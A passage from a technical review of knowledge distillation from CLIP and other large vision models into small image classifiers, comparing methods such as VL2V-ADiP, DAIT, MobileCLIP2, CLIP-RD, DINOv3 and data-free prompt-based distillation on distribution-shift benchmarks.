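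The paper's average lead over RISE is 1.5 points, which it describes as large, and RISE is ahead on VLCS. The result for smaller students is more useful for compression, since a ViT-B/16 student is as big as the teacher's image encoder. The table leaves out Terra Incognita and reports averages over the other four datasets, on which CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 79.7%.

| Student | Parameters | No teacher | Plain distillation | VL2V-ADiP |
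|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.5 | 77.7 | 80.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 73.8 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 22 million | 73.2 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 71.2 | 70.7 | 72.0 |

The ViT-S closed almost half of its gap to CLIP, and the ResNet-50 only a tenth. On PACS, the ResNet-50 lost 1.3 points with VL2V-ADiP. Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues suggest that transfer works best when student and teacher have the same kind of architecture. However, the DeiT-S gained about half as much as the ViT-S, despite having the same architecture and size. Its pretraining differs, which may matter as much as its architecture. The team reran RISE only with the larger student, so its benefit for a ResNet-50 is unclear from this comparison.

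These students lose much less than the ResNet-18 did on unseen classes, but the experiments differ in more than the type of shift. The students tested on unseen styles started from ImageNet pretraining and trained on several other styles of the same objects, while those tested on unseen classes were trained from scratch. A fair comparison would test the same student on both shifts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PracticalDG*, come closer by changing style and classes together. Their student has to name familiar objects in a new style and label anything else "unknown", which is easier than naming a new class from its description. Their method corrects the mistakes of the teacher, CLIP. If CLIP gives 0.6 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the right one, the method adds 0.6 to the right one, which then scores highest at 0.9, and rescales the scores into probabilities. The student still learns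 from CLIP's scores for the other classes, which would be lost if a filter discarded the image. Chen, Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially when training data are scarce.

### Intermediate teachers and other recent work

A student that cannot copy CLIP directly might learn more from a model between the two. *DAIT* (He, Li and Wu, 2026) inserts such a model, called an intermediate teacher, between a large teacher, ConvNeXt-XXLarge from OpenCLIP, and a ResNet-18 student. The intermediate teacher, RegNet-Y-1.6GF, is a small convolutional network with slightly fewer parameters than the student, so its purpose is to translate and select information.

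In the first stage, the RegNet learns to match the large model's image features and its similarities to the class texts. The weight on the true labels rises during training, so the RegNet specialises in the task. In the second stage, the RegNet is frozen and the student learns to match the RegNet's last feature map, again with a growing weight on the labels.

He and colleagues tested this on five datasets of birds, aircraft, dogs and cars. A ResNet-18 averaged 62.2% accuracy without a teacher, 66.2% with plain distillation from CLIP, 68.0% with VL2Lite (the best earlier method for this task) and 77.7% with DAIT. RISE averaged 64.9%, less than plain distillation. This is not surprising, because its text penalty is meant to correct for changes of style and there are none here.

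None of these results measure performance under a shift, because the training and test images come from the same datasets and show the same classes. One test cuts the training data to 30%, and DAIT's lead over VL2Lite on cars grows from 12 points to 29, but that measures how well the student learns from few examples. The final student also has an ordinary classifier for its training classes, so it can't accept a new class name. DAIT deliberately discards knowledge from the large model that doesn't help with the task, and a student may need some of that knowledge for unseen classes or styles.

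It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from CLIP, because He and colleagues report no run in which the RegNet learned from the labels alone and then taught the student. Their conventional teacher, a ResNet-152, cannot serve as that control because it was distilled by other methods.

Some other recent studies do measure distribution shift. In *The Professor*, Algadhi, Alzuhair and colleagues (2026) distill two large CLIP-style teachers into a ViT-B/16 CLIP through its prompts and test it on classes with and without labelled training examples. Adding the second teacher raised the harmonic mean of the two accuracies by 0.16 points on Caltech-101 (everyday objects) and by 5.78 points on EuroSAT (satellite images). The gain depends heavily on the dataset, and a ViT-B/16 is still a fairly large student.

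*Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) studies domain shift in a different task, labelling every pixel of an image. It finds that conventional distillation from large pretrained models preserves accuracy on the training domain but often fails to pass on the teacher's ability to handle new domains. The problem is worse when the student, like the ResNet-18 in the class-shift experiments, has had no large-scale pretraining. The paper proposes that the student first learn general features from the teacher and only then train on the task.

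## Compact models distilled from large backbones on very large image collections

Most of the students covered so far were trained on a single labelled dataset, often ImageNet. A student trained on millions or billions of varied images might do better on sketches because of its teacher, or because it has seen more kinds of image. Separating the two effects requires comparing it with a model of the same size trained on the same images without the teacher. Of the four projects below, only Meta's DINOv3, which uses the largest teacher, lacks this control.

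### Storing the teacher's outputs with the dataset

Running a large teacher at every training step takes a great deal of compute when the dataset is large. Faghri, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact*, instead ran the teacher once and saved its outputs. For each ImageNet image, they generated 400 random alterations, such as crops and flips, and stored each alteration's settings with the teacher's ten highest class probabilities. The stored data took up 61 GB. Any later student can recreate the altered images from their settings and learn to match the stored probabilities with a KL loss, without using the labels. Training the student this way takes no more compute than ordinary training.

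Their teacher is an ensemble of four ResNeXt convolutional networks pretrained on Instagram photographs. They chose it after comparing 80 pretrained models and ensembles of those models, and found that the most accurate models were usually not the best teachers. The students range from small MobileNets to transformers.

A distilled ResNet-50 scored 1.7 points higher on ImageNet, 3.5 higher on ImageNet-V2 and 10.0 higher on ImageNet-R than the same network with ordinary ImageNet training. Its training set contained no Instagram photographs, so the gain came from the teacher's outputs and the alterations. Like Discrete Adversarial Distillation, this method improved accuracy on renditions without adding renditions to the training set.

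### MobileCLIP2

Apple later applied the same idea to CLIP models small enough for phones. In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) used DFN-2B, a filtered collection of 1.9 billion image-caption pairs from the web. They stored the vectors that two ViT-L/14 CLIP teachers produce for each image, its original caption and five captions written by another model, which enlarged the dataset from 65 to 162 terabytes. The students' image encoders have 11 to 322 million parameters, and the smallest takes 1.5 milliseconds per image on an iPhone 12 Pro Max.

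The loss works on a batch of $b$ image-caption pairs. For each image, every model gives a probability to each caption in the batch, and for each caption, a probability to each image. The student matches both sets of probabilities to those of the $K=2$ teachers:

$$\frac{1}{2bK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{(k)}_{\text{image }i}\,\Vert\,S_{\text{image }i}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{(k)}_{\text{caption }i}\,\Vert\,S_{\text{caption }i}\big)\Big]$$

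CLIP's own loss treats every caption except the image's own as equally wrong. If a batch contains two photographs of spaniels, the teachers may give each photograph some probability of matching the other's caption, and the student learns that the two are related. The final models use only this distillation loss, without the ordinary CLIP loss. The similarities also need less sharpening than in the original CLIP, which multiplies them by 100. Factors of 50 to 90 worked best, depending on the teacher.

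Both teachers are larger than the students, but they also trained on DFN-2B, so they add hardly any new images to the distillation. The table compares the students with ordinary CLIP models trained on the same collection. Each model processed 13 billion samples during training. The last column is an average over shifted versions of ImageNet, but Faghri and colleagues do not list the versions.

| Model | Image encoder, millions of parameters | Teachers | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
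|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP2-S0 | 11.4 | yes | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| MobileCLIP2-S2 | 35.7 | yes | 77.2 | 64.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.2 | no | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| MobileCLIP2-B | 86.3 | yes | 79.4 | 66.4 |
| MobileCLIP2-S3 | 125.1 | yes | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 304.3 | no | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| MobileCLIP2-L/14 | 304.3 | yes | 81.9 | 70.2 |

The ViT-L/14 trained without teachers appears to be one of the two teachers. The base-size student scores 3.2 points higher than its control on ImageNet and 4.1 points higher on the shifted sets, which closes a little over 60% of the control's gap to the ViT-L/14 on both. A student the same size as the teacher gains 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively.

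The students also trained on the synthetic captions, so some of the 4.1-point gain on the shifted sets is probably due to the captions rather than the teachers. A smaller experiment with 12.8 million pairs measured the two effects separately, though only on ordinary test sets and with an earlier pair of teachers. ImageNet accuracy was 49.9% with neither, 54.9% with synthetic captions, 59.5% with the teachers and 63.0% with both. Averaged over 38 datasets, the captions added 6.1 points and the teachers 6.5.

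The student, MobileCLIP2-B, also shows little sign of robustness beyond what its higher ImageNet accuracy would predict. A line through the two models without teachers rises by 1.25 points on the shifted sets for each point on ImageNet. At the student's ImageNet accuracy, the line predicts 66.3% on the shifted sets, and the student scores 66.4%. Two models are far too few to measure effective robustness properly, and the students with other architectures lie about a point above the line. But most of the benefit under shift seems to come from higher accuracy.

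The choice of images and teachers also affects ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy differently. The first MobileCLIP used a different web collection, DataComp-1B, and different teachers. Its base-size model scored 76.8% on ImageNet and 65.6% on the shifted sets. MobileCLIP2-B is 2.6 points better on ImageNet but only 0.8 points better under shift. Faghri and colleagues say their new dataset gives weaker results in matching images to captions because it is biased toward classification, and ImageNet in particular. The same bias could explain the small gain under shift.

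### Teachers that have seen more than their students

In the opposite arrangement, the student trains on a much smaller dataset than the teacher. In *CLIP-RD*, Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026) train students on about 9.4 million captioned images from two public collections, CC3M and CC12M. Their main teacher is a ViT-L/14 CLIP pretrained on LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images. The students' image encoders range from a ViT-B/16 with 86 million parameters to an EfficientNet-B0 with fewer than five million.

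The loss extends CLIP-KD, an earlier method with four parts: the ordinary CLIP loss, the squared distance between student and teacher vectors, a contrastive loss between the student's images and the teacher's captions (and the reverse), and the batch-matching loss that MobileCLIP2 uses. Chung and colleagues add two more. The first pulls each student vector toward the teacher's vector for the same image or caption and away from the others in the batch. It also requires the similarities between student and teacher vectors to follow the same pattern for images as for captions. The second compares the teacher's image vectors with the student's caption vectors, and the student's image vectors with the teacher's caption vectors, and requires the two comparisons to agree.

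They justify the additions with a gap in the batch-matching loss. Suppose one rotation $R$ is applied to all of the student's image vectors $v$ and text vectors $s$. Then

$$(Rv)^\top(Rs) = v^\top R^\top R\,s = v^\top s$$

so none of the student's own similarities change, and the loss cannot detect that the student's space has turned away from the teacher's. This is a real limitation for the batch-matching loss by itself, but CLIP-KD's squared distance already penalises such a rotation. That may be why the additions help only a little. CLIP-KD raised the ViT-B/16 student's ImageNet accuracy from 35.5% to 55.4%, and the new terms raised it to 57.2%.

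The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, with the teachers in separate rows. "CC" stands for the two collections that every student trained on. All students with a teacher use the full CLIP-RD loss.

| Model | Teacher | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION | none | 72.8 | 65.5 | 84.7 | 59.6 |
| ViT-B/16, CC | none | 35.5 | 31.1 | 46.8 | 24.5 |
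| ViT-B/16, CC | ViT-L/14, LAION | 57.2 | 49.4 | 71.8 | 44.8 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | none | 67.1 | 59.6 | 77.9 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50, CC | none | 34.8 | 29.6 | 45.9 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-50, CC | ViT-B/16, LAION | 55.1 | 47.2 | 66.9 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-18, CC | none | 27.3 | 22.8 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| ResNet-18, CC | ViT-B/16, LAION | 38.6 | 31.9 | 46.2 | 26.2 |
| Swin-T, CC | none | 34.7 | 29.7 | 43.8 | 23.4 |
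| Swin-T, CC | ViT-B/16, CC | 39.3 | 34.5 | 51.3 | 27.9 |

The ViT-B/16 student distilled from the LAION teacher scores 25 points higher on ImageNet-R and 20 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than its control. It closes half to two-thirds of the gap between the control and the teacher on each shifted set, although the teacher was trained on more than 40 times as many images.

Comparing the Swin-T and ResNet-50 rows suggests that two-thirds to three-quarters of the ResNet-50's gain comes from its teacher's extra data, which reach the student through the teacher's outputs on ordinary captioned pictures. The ResNet-50 and the Swin-T, a small vision transformer, score almost the same on ImageNet without a teacher, and both learn from a ViT-B/16. The Swin-T's teacher was trained only on the students' images, and it raised the Swin-T by 4.6 points on ImageNet, 7.5 on ImageNet-R and 4.5 on ImageNet-Sketch.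 The ResNet-50's teacher was trained on LAION, and the gains were 20.3, 21.0 and 17.9 points. The comparison is approximate because no single student learned from both teachers.

Training the teacher on broader data does not clearly make a student more robust for its level of accuracy. The ResNet-18 with a LAION teacher and the Swin-T with a CC teacher score within one point of each other on ImageNet, but the Swin-T scores about five points higher on ImageNet-R and nearly two points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. The Swin-T's architecture may explain the difference, but these results show no extra robustness from the LAION teacher. As with MobileCLIP2, accuracy under distribution shift rose with general accuracy.

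### DINOv3's distilled family

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger teacher, a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters trained without labels or captions. Most of its training images come from Instagram, including a curated set of 1,689 million called LVD-1689M. Unlabeled ImageNet images also made up 10% of the training batches, so the teacher was well trained on the benchmark's images. The report does not restate which images the students used, but *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025), a robotics study that uses the smallest student, lists LVD-1689M.

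The students are five vision transformers with 21 to 840 million parameters and four ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks, with 29 to 198 million. They train with the teacher's own self-supervised objective:

$$L_{\text{DINO}} + L_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

In the first loss term, the student and teacher receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to predict the teacher's output. In the second, the student receives the image with some patches hidden and predicts the teacher's output for those patches. The third spreads apart the vectors in a batch. During normal training, the teacher is a running average of the student's weights. For distillation, Siméoni and colleagues replace it with the frozen 6.7-billion-parameter model.

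One pass of the teacher takes about 300 times as much compute as a pass of the smallest student. Several students therefore train in parallel on the same images and share each teacher output, which reduces the total compute.

The next table gives the percent accuracy of a linear classifier on each model's frozen features. The "ImageNet" column uses the standard validation images with revised labels. ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of everyday objects.

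| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6,716 million | 90.4 | 91.1 | 79.0 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3 | 90.0 | 78.6 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 88.0 | 68.8 | 54.6 |
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 |

Siméoni and colleagues conclude that smaller models can inherit the strength of larger ones "with little or no loss of quality". That holds for the ViT-H+ and nearly for the ViT-L. The ViT-S is within 3.4 points of the teacher on ImageNet but 31 points behind it on ImageNet-R and 28 behind on ObjectNet. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much a small student has lost, even with an excellent teacher and billions of training images.

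Their main results do not include a model of the same size trained on the same images without the large teacher. The nearest comparison is with ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger labelled version of ImageNet. At the base size and a resolution of 256 pixels, the distilled ConvNeXt scores 77.2% on ImageNet-R and the supervised one scores 57.3%. On ObjectNet, the scores are 56.2% and 53.6%, and on ImageNet the distilled model is 0.8 points behind. The two models differ in their training images, use of labels and teacher, so the 20-point lead on ImageNet-R cannot be credited to distillation alone.

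### How much the student's own images add

An indirect comparison for the previous generation, DINOv2, suggests that the teacher matters more than the student's training images. On ImageNet-R, the Proteus ViT-B, which learned from DINOv2 on ImageNet images alone, scored about 13 points higher than DeiT's ViT-B. Meta's DINOv2 ViT-B learned from a larger model on a far larger collection and scores 68.4% in Siméoni and colleagues' tests, so the larger collection added at most another five points. For ViT-S, Proteus scored 4.5 points higher than DeiT, and Meta's model scored 3.0 points higher than Proteus. Meta's models were also tested on larger images and had larger teachers, both of which probably inflate their lead over Proteus.

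The student's training images also matter, however. The ViT-B/16 trained without a teacher on 9.4 million captioned images scores only 35.5% on ImageNet but 46.8% on ImageNet-R. DeiT's ViT-B scores 48 points higher on ImageNet but only four points higher on ImageNet-R. Varied captioned images thus bring a model that is weak on ImageNet close to a strong ImageNet classifier on renditions, although the two models also differ in how they learn and classify.

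### No tests against adversarial examples

None of the results above involve an attack on a compact model. Faghri and colleagues report no adversarial tests for MobileCLIP2. Chung and colleagues report none either, and their ImageNet-C tests use corruptions, not attacks. The robustness tests listed for the reinforced ImageNet models are also natural shifts and corruptions. In DINOv3's main results, "Adversarial" refers to ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs. High scores on such sets don't imply resistance to attack, since ordinary CLIP models do well on renditions but lack that resistance.

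## Distilling CLIP without the original images

All the students described so far learned from real images or altered versions of them, but sometimes no real images are available. OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private, and someone who needs a small model for a new task may have only a list of category names. Data-free distillation synthesises the training images instead, usually using the teacher.

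Chen, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Vision-Language Foundation Models*, tried to distill a ViT-B/32 CLIP into a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 without the original images. They wanted a classifier for a few named categories that would work equally well on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

### From category names to a student

The basic pipeline has five steps:

1. Write a prompt for each category, such as "A dog", and encode it with CLIP's text encoder.
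2. Give the decoder of a VQGAN, the image autoencoder that DAD also used, a starting grid of vectors $z$, from which it produces a picture.
3. Encode the picture with CLIP's image encoder, and adjust $z$ so that the picture's vector moves closer to the prompt's. Repeat 500 times.
4. Produce 3,000 pictures per category in this way.
5. Train the student to match CLIP's judgement of the finished pictures.

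With $G$ for the decoder, $t$ for the prompt and $d$ for a squared distance based on the angle between two vectors, steps 2 and 3 solve

$$\min_{z}\ d\big(E_{\text{im}}(G(z)),\,E_{\text{lang}}(t)\big)$$

This is a gradient search like PGD, except that it has no perturbation radius and moves toward a text. The weights of CLIP and the VQGAN stay fixed. For a finished picture $\hat{x}$ and $M$ categories, the student then minimises

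$$\sum_{c=1}^{M}\big|\,S_c(\hat{x})-d\big(E_{\text{im}}(\hat{x}),E_{\text{lang}}(t_c)\big)\big|$$

so it learns how far the picture is from every category, which carries the same kind of information as soft labels.

"Data-free" means that the method uses no images from CLIP's training set or from the task. It still relies on real images indirectly, since the VQGAN was trained on them and the student starts from a pretrained backbone, although Chen and colleagues do not name the backbone's pretraining data.

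The plain version of the pipeline produces pictures that look nearly the same for each class. All 3,000 searches for "elephant" target the same text vector and differ only in their starting points, so they tend to end in similar places. The prompt also names no style, so nothing pushes the search toward a sketch or a cartoon. A student trained on these pictures is unlikely to learn to recognise an elephant drawn in pencil.

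### Three ways to vary the prompt

Chen and colleagues vary the text instead of changing the image search, since a different text vector gives the search a different target.

Mix-Prompt uses a list of 86 style words collected from the internet, in prompts such as "dog in the style of mosaic". It draws two styles for the same category and blends their text vectors in random proportions, so the target for a picture might lie 30% of the way from "mosaic" to "woodcut". The list leaves out the names of the styles in the test sets, such as "cartoon" and "sketch", but it includes "comic", "pencil illustration", "charcoal" and "oil paints", so the test styles were not really unknown.

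Random-Prompt does without the list. CLIP's text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each word in a fixed table. Chen and colleagues invent a style word by sampling its vector $V$ at random. For each coordinate $k$,

$$V_k = \mu_k + e\,\varepsilon_k\,\sigma_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over the whole table. They set $e$ to 10, so most invented words lie far outside the range of real ones. With $e$ at 1, average accuracy on PACS was 66.3%, compared with 69.0% at 10.

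Contrastive-Prompt starts from such an invented word and then adjusts it to make the whole prompt unlike the others. With $T$ for the prompt's text vector, it minimises

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(\cos(T,T^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(\cos(T,T_b^-)/\tau)}$$

The vectors $T_b^-$ come from other prompts in the batch and from 2,048 earlier prompts kept in memory. $T^+$ is the same prompt with the letters of "in the style of" shuffled and the category name unchanged. Pushing a prompt away only from others of its own category worked less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the invented style could then drift toward another category and produce pictures that mix two classes.

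*PromptStyler* (2023) also learns style words in CLIP's text space, but it trains a linear classifier directly on the resulting text vectors, without generating images. This avoids the slow image search, but the classifier still needs features from CLIP's image encoder, so the method does not produce a smaller model.

### Results on shifted images

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the domains of each dataset. PACS covers seven categories in four styles. VLCS and ImageCLEF combine photographs from several collections. VisDA has synthetic and real images of 12 categories. No student trained on images from these datasets.

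| Model | PACS | VLCS | ImageCLEF | VisDA, synthetic | VisDA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 94.2 | 75.3 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 82.1 |
| ResNet-18, plain prompt | 52.8 | 57.9 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-18, Mix-Prompt | 72.7 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-18, Random-Prompt | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 |
| ResNet-18, Contrastive-Prompt | 76.6 | 74.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
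| ResNet-50, plain prompt | 55.6 | 63.9 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50, Contrastive-Prompt | 78.3 | 76.0 | 83.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

Varying the prompts helped most on PACS, where the styles differ most. The ResNet-18 gained 24 points there and closed 58% of the gap between the plain student and CLIP. Most of that gain comes from having some variety in the prompts, since Mix-Prompt reached 71.2% with only ten styles.

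The students still struggled with sketches. The plain student scored 25.3%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing. Contrastive-Prompt raised this to 52.8%, while CLIP scored 84.1%. Accuracy on sketches kept rising as more pictures were generated, whereas a few were enough for the other three styles.

The near-tie with CLIP on VLCS is less impressive than it looks because CLIP did poorly there with the bare prompt "A [class]". The ViT-B/16 CLIP in the earlier comparison of domain-generalisation methods scored 82.3% on the same benchmark. Varying the prompts had almost no effect on VisDA's synthetic pictures, where the ResNet-18 gained 0.1 points and the ResNet-50 lost 0.2, so more varied prompts do not help with every kind of shift.

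### Compared with real images

Chen and colleagues did not distil the same student from CLIP on real images, so they could not measure how much performance is lost by using synthetic ones. In their only comparison with real data, they fine-tuned both the distilled students and ImageNet-pretrained networks on one to 16 labelled images per category. The distilled students did clearly better, but unlike the ImageNet networks, they had already trained on thousands of images of exactly those categories.

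In the earlier tests on image styles, the ViT-B/16 students averaged 90.3% without a teacher. They trained on real pictures from the three PACS styles they weren't tested on. Their average is 12 points above the data-free ResNet-50, although a ViT-B/16 is a larger network.

*Open-Vocabulary Customization from CLIP via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares generated pictures with real photographs more directly. The paper distills a ViT-B/32 CLIP into a ResNet-18 for 11 tasks of about 100 categories each, one from Caltech-101 and ten from ImageNet. With 64 generated pictures per category, the student scored 61.3% on Caltech-101 and averaged 65.2% on the ImageNet tasks. With only four real photographs per category and ordinary augmentation, it scored higher, at 83.1% and 72.9%. Adding 24 pictures generated to resemble those four photographs raised the scores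 to 84.8% and 74.5%.

The tests for the 11 tasks use ordinary photographs, so they do not measure robustness to distribution shift. The use of ordinary photographs probably also explains why style prompts helped much less than on PACS, raising average accuracy from 60.6% with plain prompts to 64.2%.

Styles can also change what a picture shows. In one example from Wei and colleagues, CLIP could no longer tell whether a stylised skyscraper was a skyscraper, a mountain or a cloud. They therefore added a classification loss to the image search, which requires CLIP to pick out the picture's intended category from all the categories in the task. This raised the average only to 64.8%. The choice of styles mattered more. On Caltech-101, 16 hand-picked words such as "photo", "natural" and "realistic" gave 61.3%, and 86 styles from the internet gave 60.5%.

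A method that starts from class names alone works poorly on some subjects. On 102 kinds of flower, the student scored 15.8%, partly because CLIP treated "globe-flower" as a globe and a flower. Adding "a type of flower" to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.1%, and adding example photographs raised it to 74.7%.

### Why older data-free methods fail on CLIP

Earlier methods such as DeepInversion also search for images that the teacher assigns to a category. To keep the images realistic, they favour those whose features match the averages and variances that the teacher's batch normalisation layers stored during training. Vision transformers usually have no such layers, so both teams tested these methods on CLIP's ResNet-50.

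On PACS, Chen and colleagues found that DeepInversion produced a student with 55.1% accuracy, while three other methods gave 20% to 32%. Contrastive-Prompt reached 68.8% with the same teacher, but adding the batch-normalisation term lowered accuracy to 62.2%. On Wei and colleagues' 11 tasks, three older methods averaged about 7% with CLIP as the teacher but 45% to 55% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

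CLIP's stored statistics come from web pictures, where people and printed text are common, so images that match them tend to show faces or bits of lettering, whatever the category. Their realism comes from the VQGAN. When Wei and colleagues optimised the pixels directly, accuracy on two ImageNet tasks was about 34%, compared with 62.5% and 65.0% with a VQGAN trained on ImageNet. A VQGAN trained on OpenImages did slightly worse, at 59.4% and 63.7%, so using the ImageNet one brings in some knowledge of the test data.

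### Would newer image generators do better?

VQGANs are old, and diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion make far more realistic pictures. But diffusion models are hard to use in the same search because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step. Wei and colleagues found that even five steps needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory.

A simpler option is to prompt an image generator and train directly on the images it produces. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion. The generated images replace CLIP's missing training data, and distilling on them while CLIP learns new tasks limits how much it forgets. The method is meant to preserve CLIP's knowledge rather than produce a smaller model.

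In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-looking pictures make better training data, using 13 openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025. With each generator, they made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on those pictures and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the generators. The last column gives the same classifier's accuracy on new pictures from the generator it was trained on.

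| Training images | Year | Real photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | | 73.0 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

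The oldest generator was the most useful and the newest the least. Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the decline as consistent, but it is uneven, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two older models. One possible reason for the decline, shown in the last column, is that the newest generators' pictures are very easy to tell apart, because many show one clear object centred on a plain or blurred background. Chen and colleagues had much the same problem with the plain prompt, which produced too narrow a range of pictures for each category.

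Prompt detail makes a large difference here too. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts. This helped most with the generators that had done worst with class names, but it needs the real photographs, which a data-free method doesn't have. *Attributed Synthetic Data Generation for Zero-shot Domain-specific Image Classification* (2025) avoids that requirement by writing prompts with varied attributes, and finds that they produce more diverse images than a basic prompt.

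Detailed prompts did little to improve the texture of synthetic images. Classifiers limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches lost far more accuracy from training on synthetic images than classifiers that saw only depth maps, which show shape without texture. Part of the loss comes from the autoencoder inside these generators. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder and trained on the output, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for classifiers that saw only fine detail it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

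These classifiers were trained with class names as labels, without a teacher. CLIP could correct for pictures that don't match their prompt, and Wei and colleagues found that training on CLIP's outputs beat training on hard labels (63.6% against 57.8%). But a teacher can't add variety that the pictures lack, so using a recent generator in the data-free pipeline with class names as prompts seems unlikely to help much.

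### Generated training images and natural shifts

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested only ordinary ImageNet photographs. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested the robustness of models that other groups had trained on images from Stable Diffusion. In the table, "kept" means accuracy on the harder images as a percentage of accuracy on the easier ones. The uncommon settings come from FOCUS, a set of photographs of familiar objects in odd places or conditions, such as an aeroplane in a forest.

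| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Kept under corruptions | Kept in uncommon settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1 | 66 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9 | 34 | 44 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8 | 70 | 50 |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0 | 50 | 50 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 400 million real | 68.3 | 67 | 63 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 371 million generated | 55.1 | 43 | 54 |

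Training on generated images hurts most under corruptions such as noise and blur. Singh and colleagues attribute this to generated images looking clean, whereas real photographs already contain some noise and blur. The models trained on generated images were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which the next section covers. In uncommon settings, the closest test here to a natural shift, the two supervised models kept as large a share of their accuracy as the versions trained on real images, but they started from a much lower accuracy.

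Generated data may work better for renditions. Models trained on it were reasonably well calibrated on ImageNet-R (their confidence roughly matched their accuracy) but poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the generators learned from web images, which include many cartoons and sketches. A student trained on generated drawings also learns the new style directly from examples, unlike DAD's students.

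For a ViT-B trained on 16 million generated images, the best prompts depended on the test. Captions gave the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 60%, compared with 55% for CLIP's standard templates and 51% for class names. Captions also did best in uncommon settings, where the model kept 59% of its accuracy, compared with 50% for either alternative. Under corruptions, the templates did best, and the model kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 44% for captions.

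Mixing real and generated images helped most when the training set was small. A CLIP model trained on 64 million real images reached 55% accuracy on ImageNet and kept 52% of its accuracy in uncommon settings. A model trained on a mixture of the same size reached 56% and kept 61%. With 371 million images, both the real set and the mixture produced models that reached 66% and kept 61%.

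## Transferring adversarial robustness without the original images

The data-free students in the previous section learned to classify images but weren't trained to resist adversarial attacks. Singh and colleagues found that models trained on generated images are easier to attack. Several groups have still tried to transfer a teacher's robustness without its training images. Their usual reason is privacy, since the classifiers that most need robustness often learn from faces, medical records or financial data that the owner can't share.

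Most of this work uses adversarially trained convolutional networks as teachers and tests the students on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

### Data Impressions

In *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models as Substitute for the Unavailable Training Data*, Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021) were early to test whether robustness survives data-free distillation. They choose an output for the teacher to give, then search for an image that produces it.

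The answers should look like ones the teacher would give on real images. In a classifier, the final layer holds one weight vector per class, and similar classes tend to have similar vectors. Nayak and colleagues use the cosine similarities between these vectors to set up a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. For "cat", it might often produce 0.8 for cat and 0.15 for dog, but rarely 0.15 for aeroplane. For each sampled answer $q$, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to solve

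$$\min_{x}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(T^t(x),\,q\big)$$

The resulting images, called Data Impressions, mostly look nothing like photographs. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on them. It never trains on adversarial examples, so any robustness has to come from the teacher's outputs and the images made from the teacher's weights.

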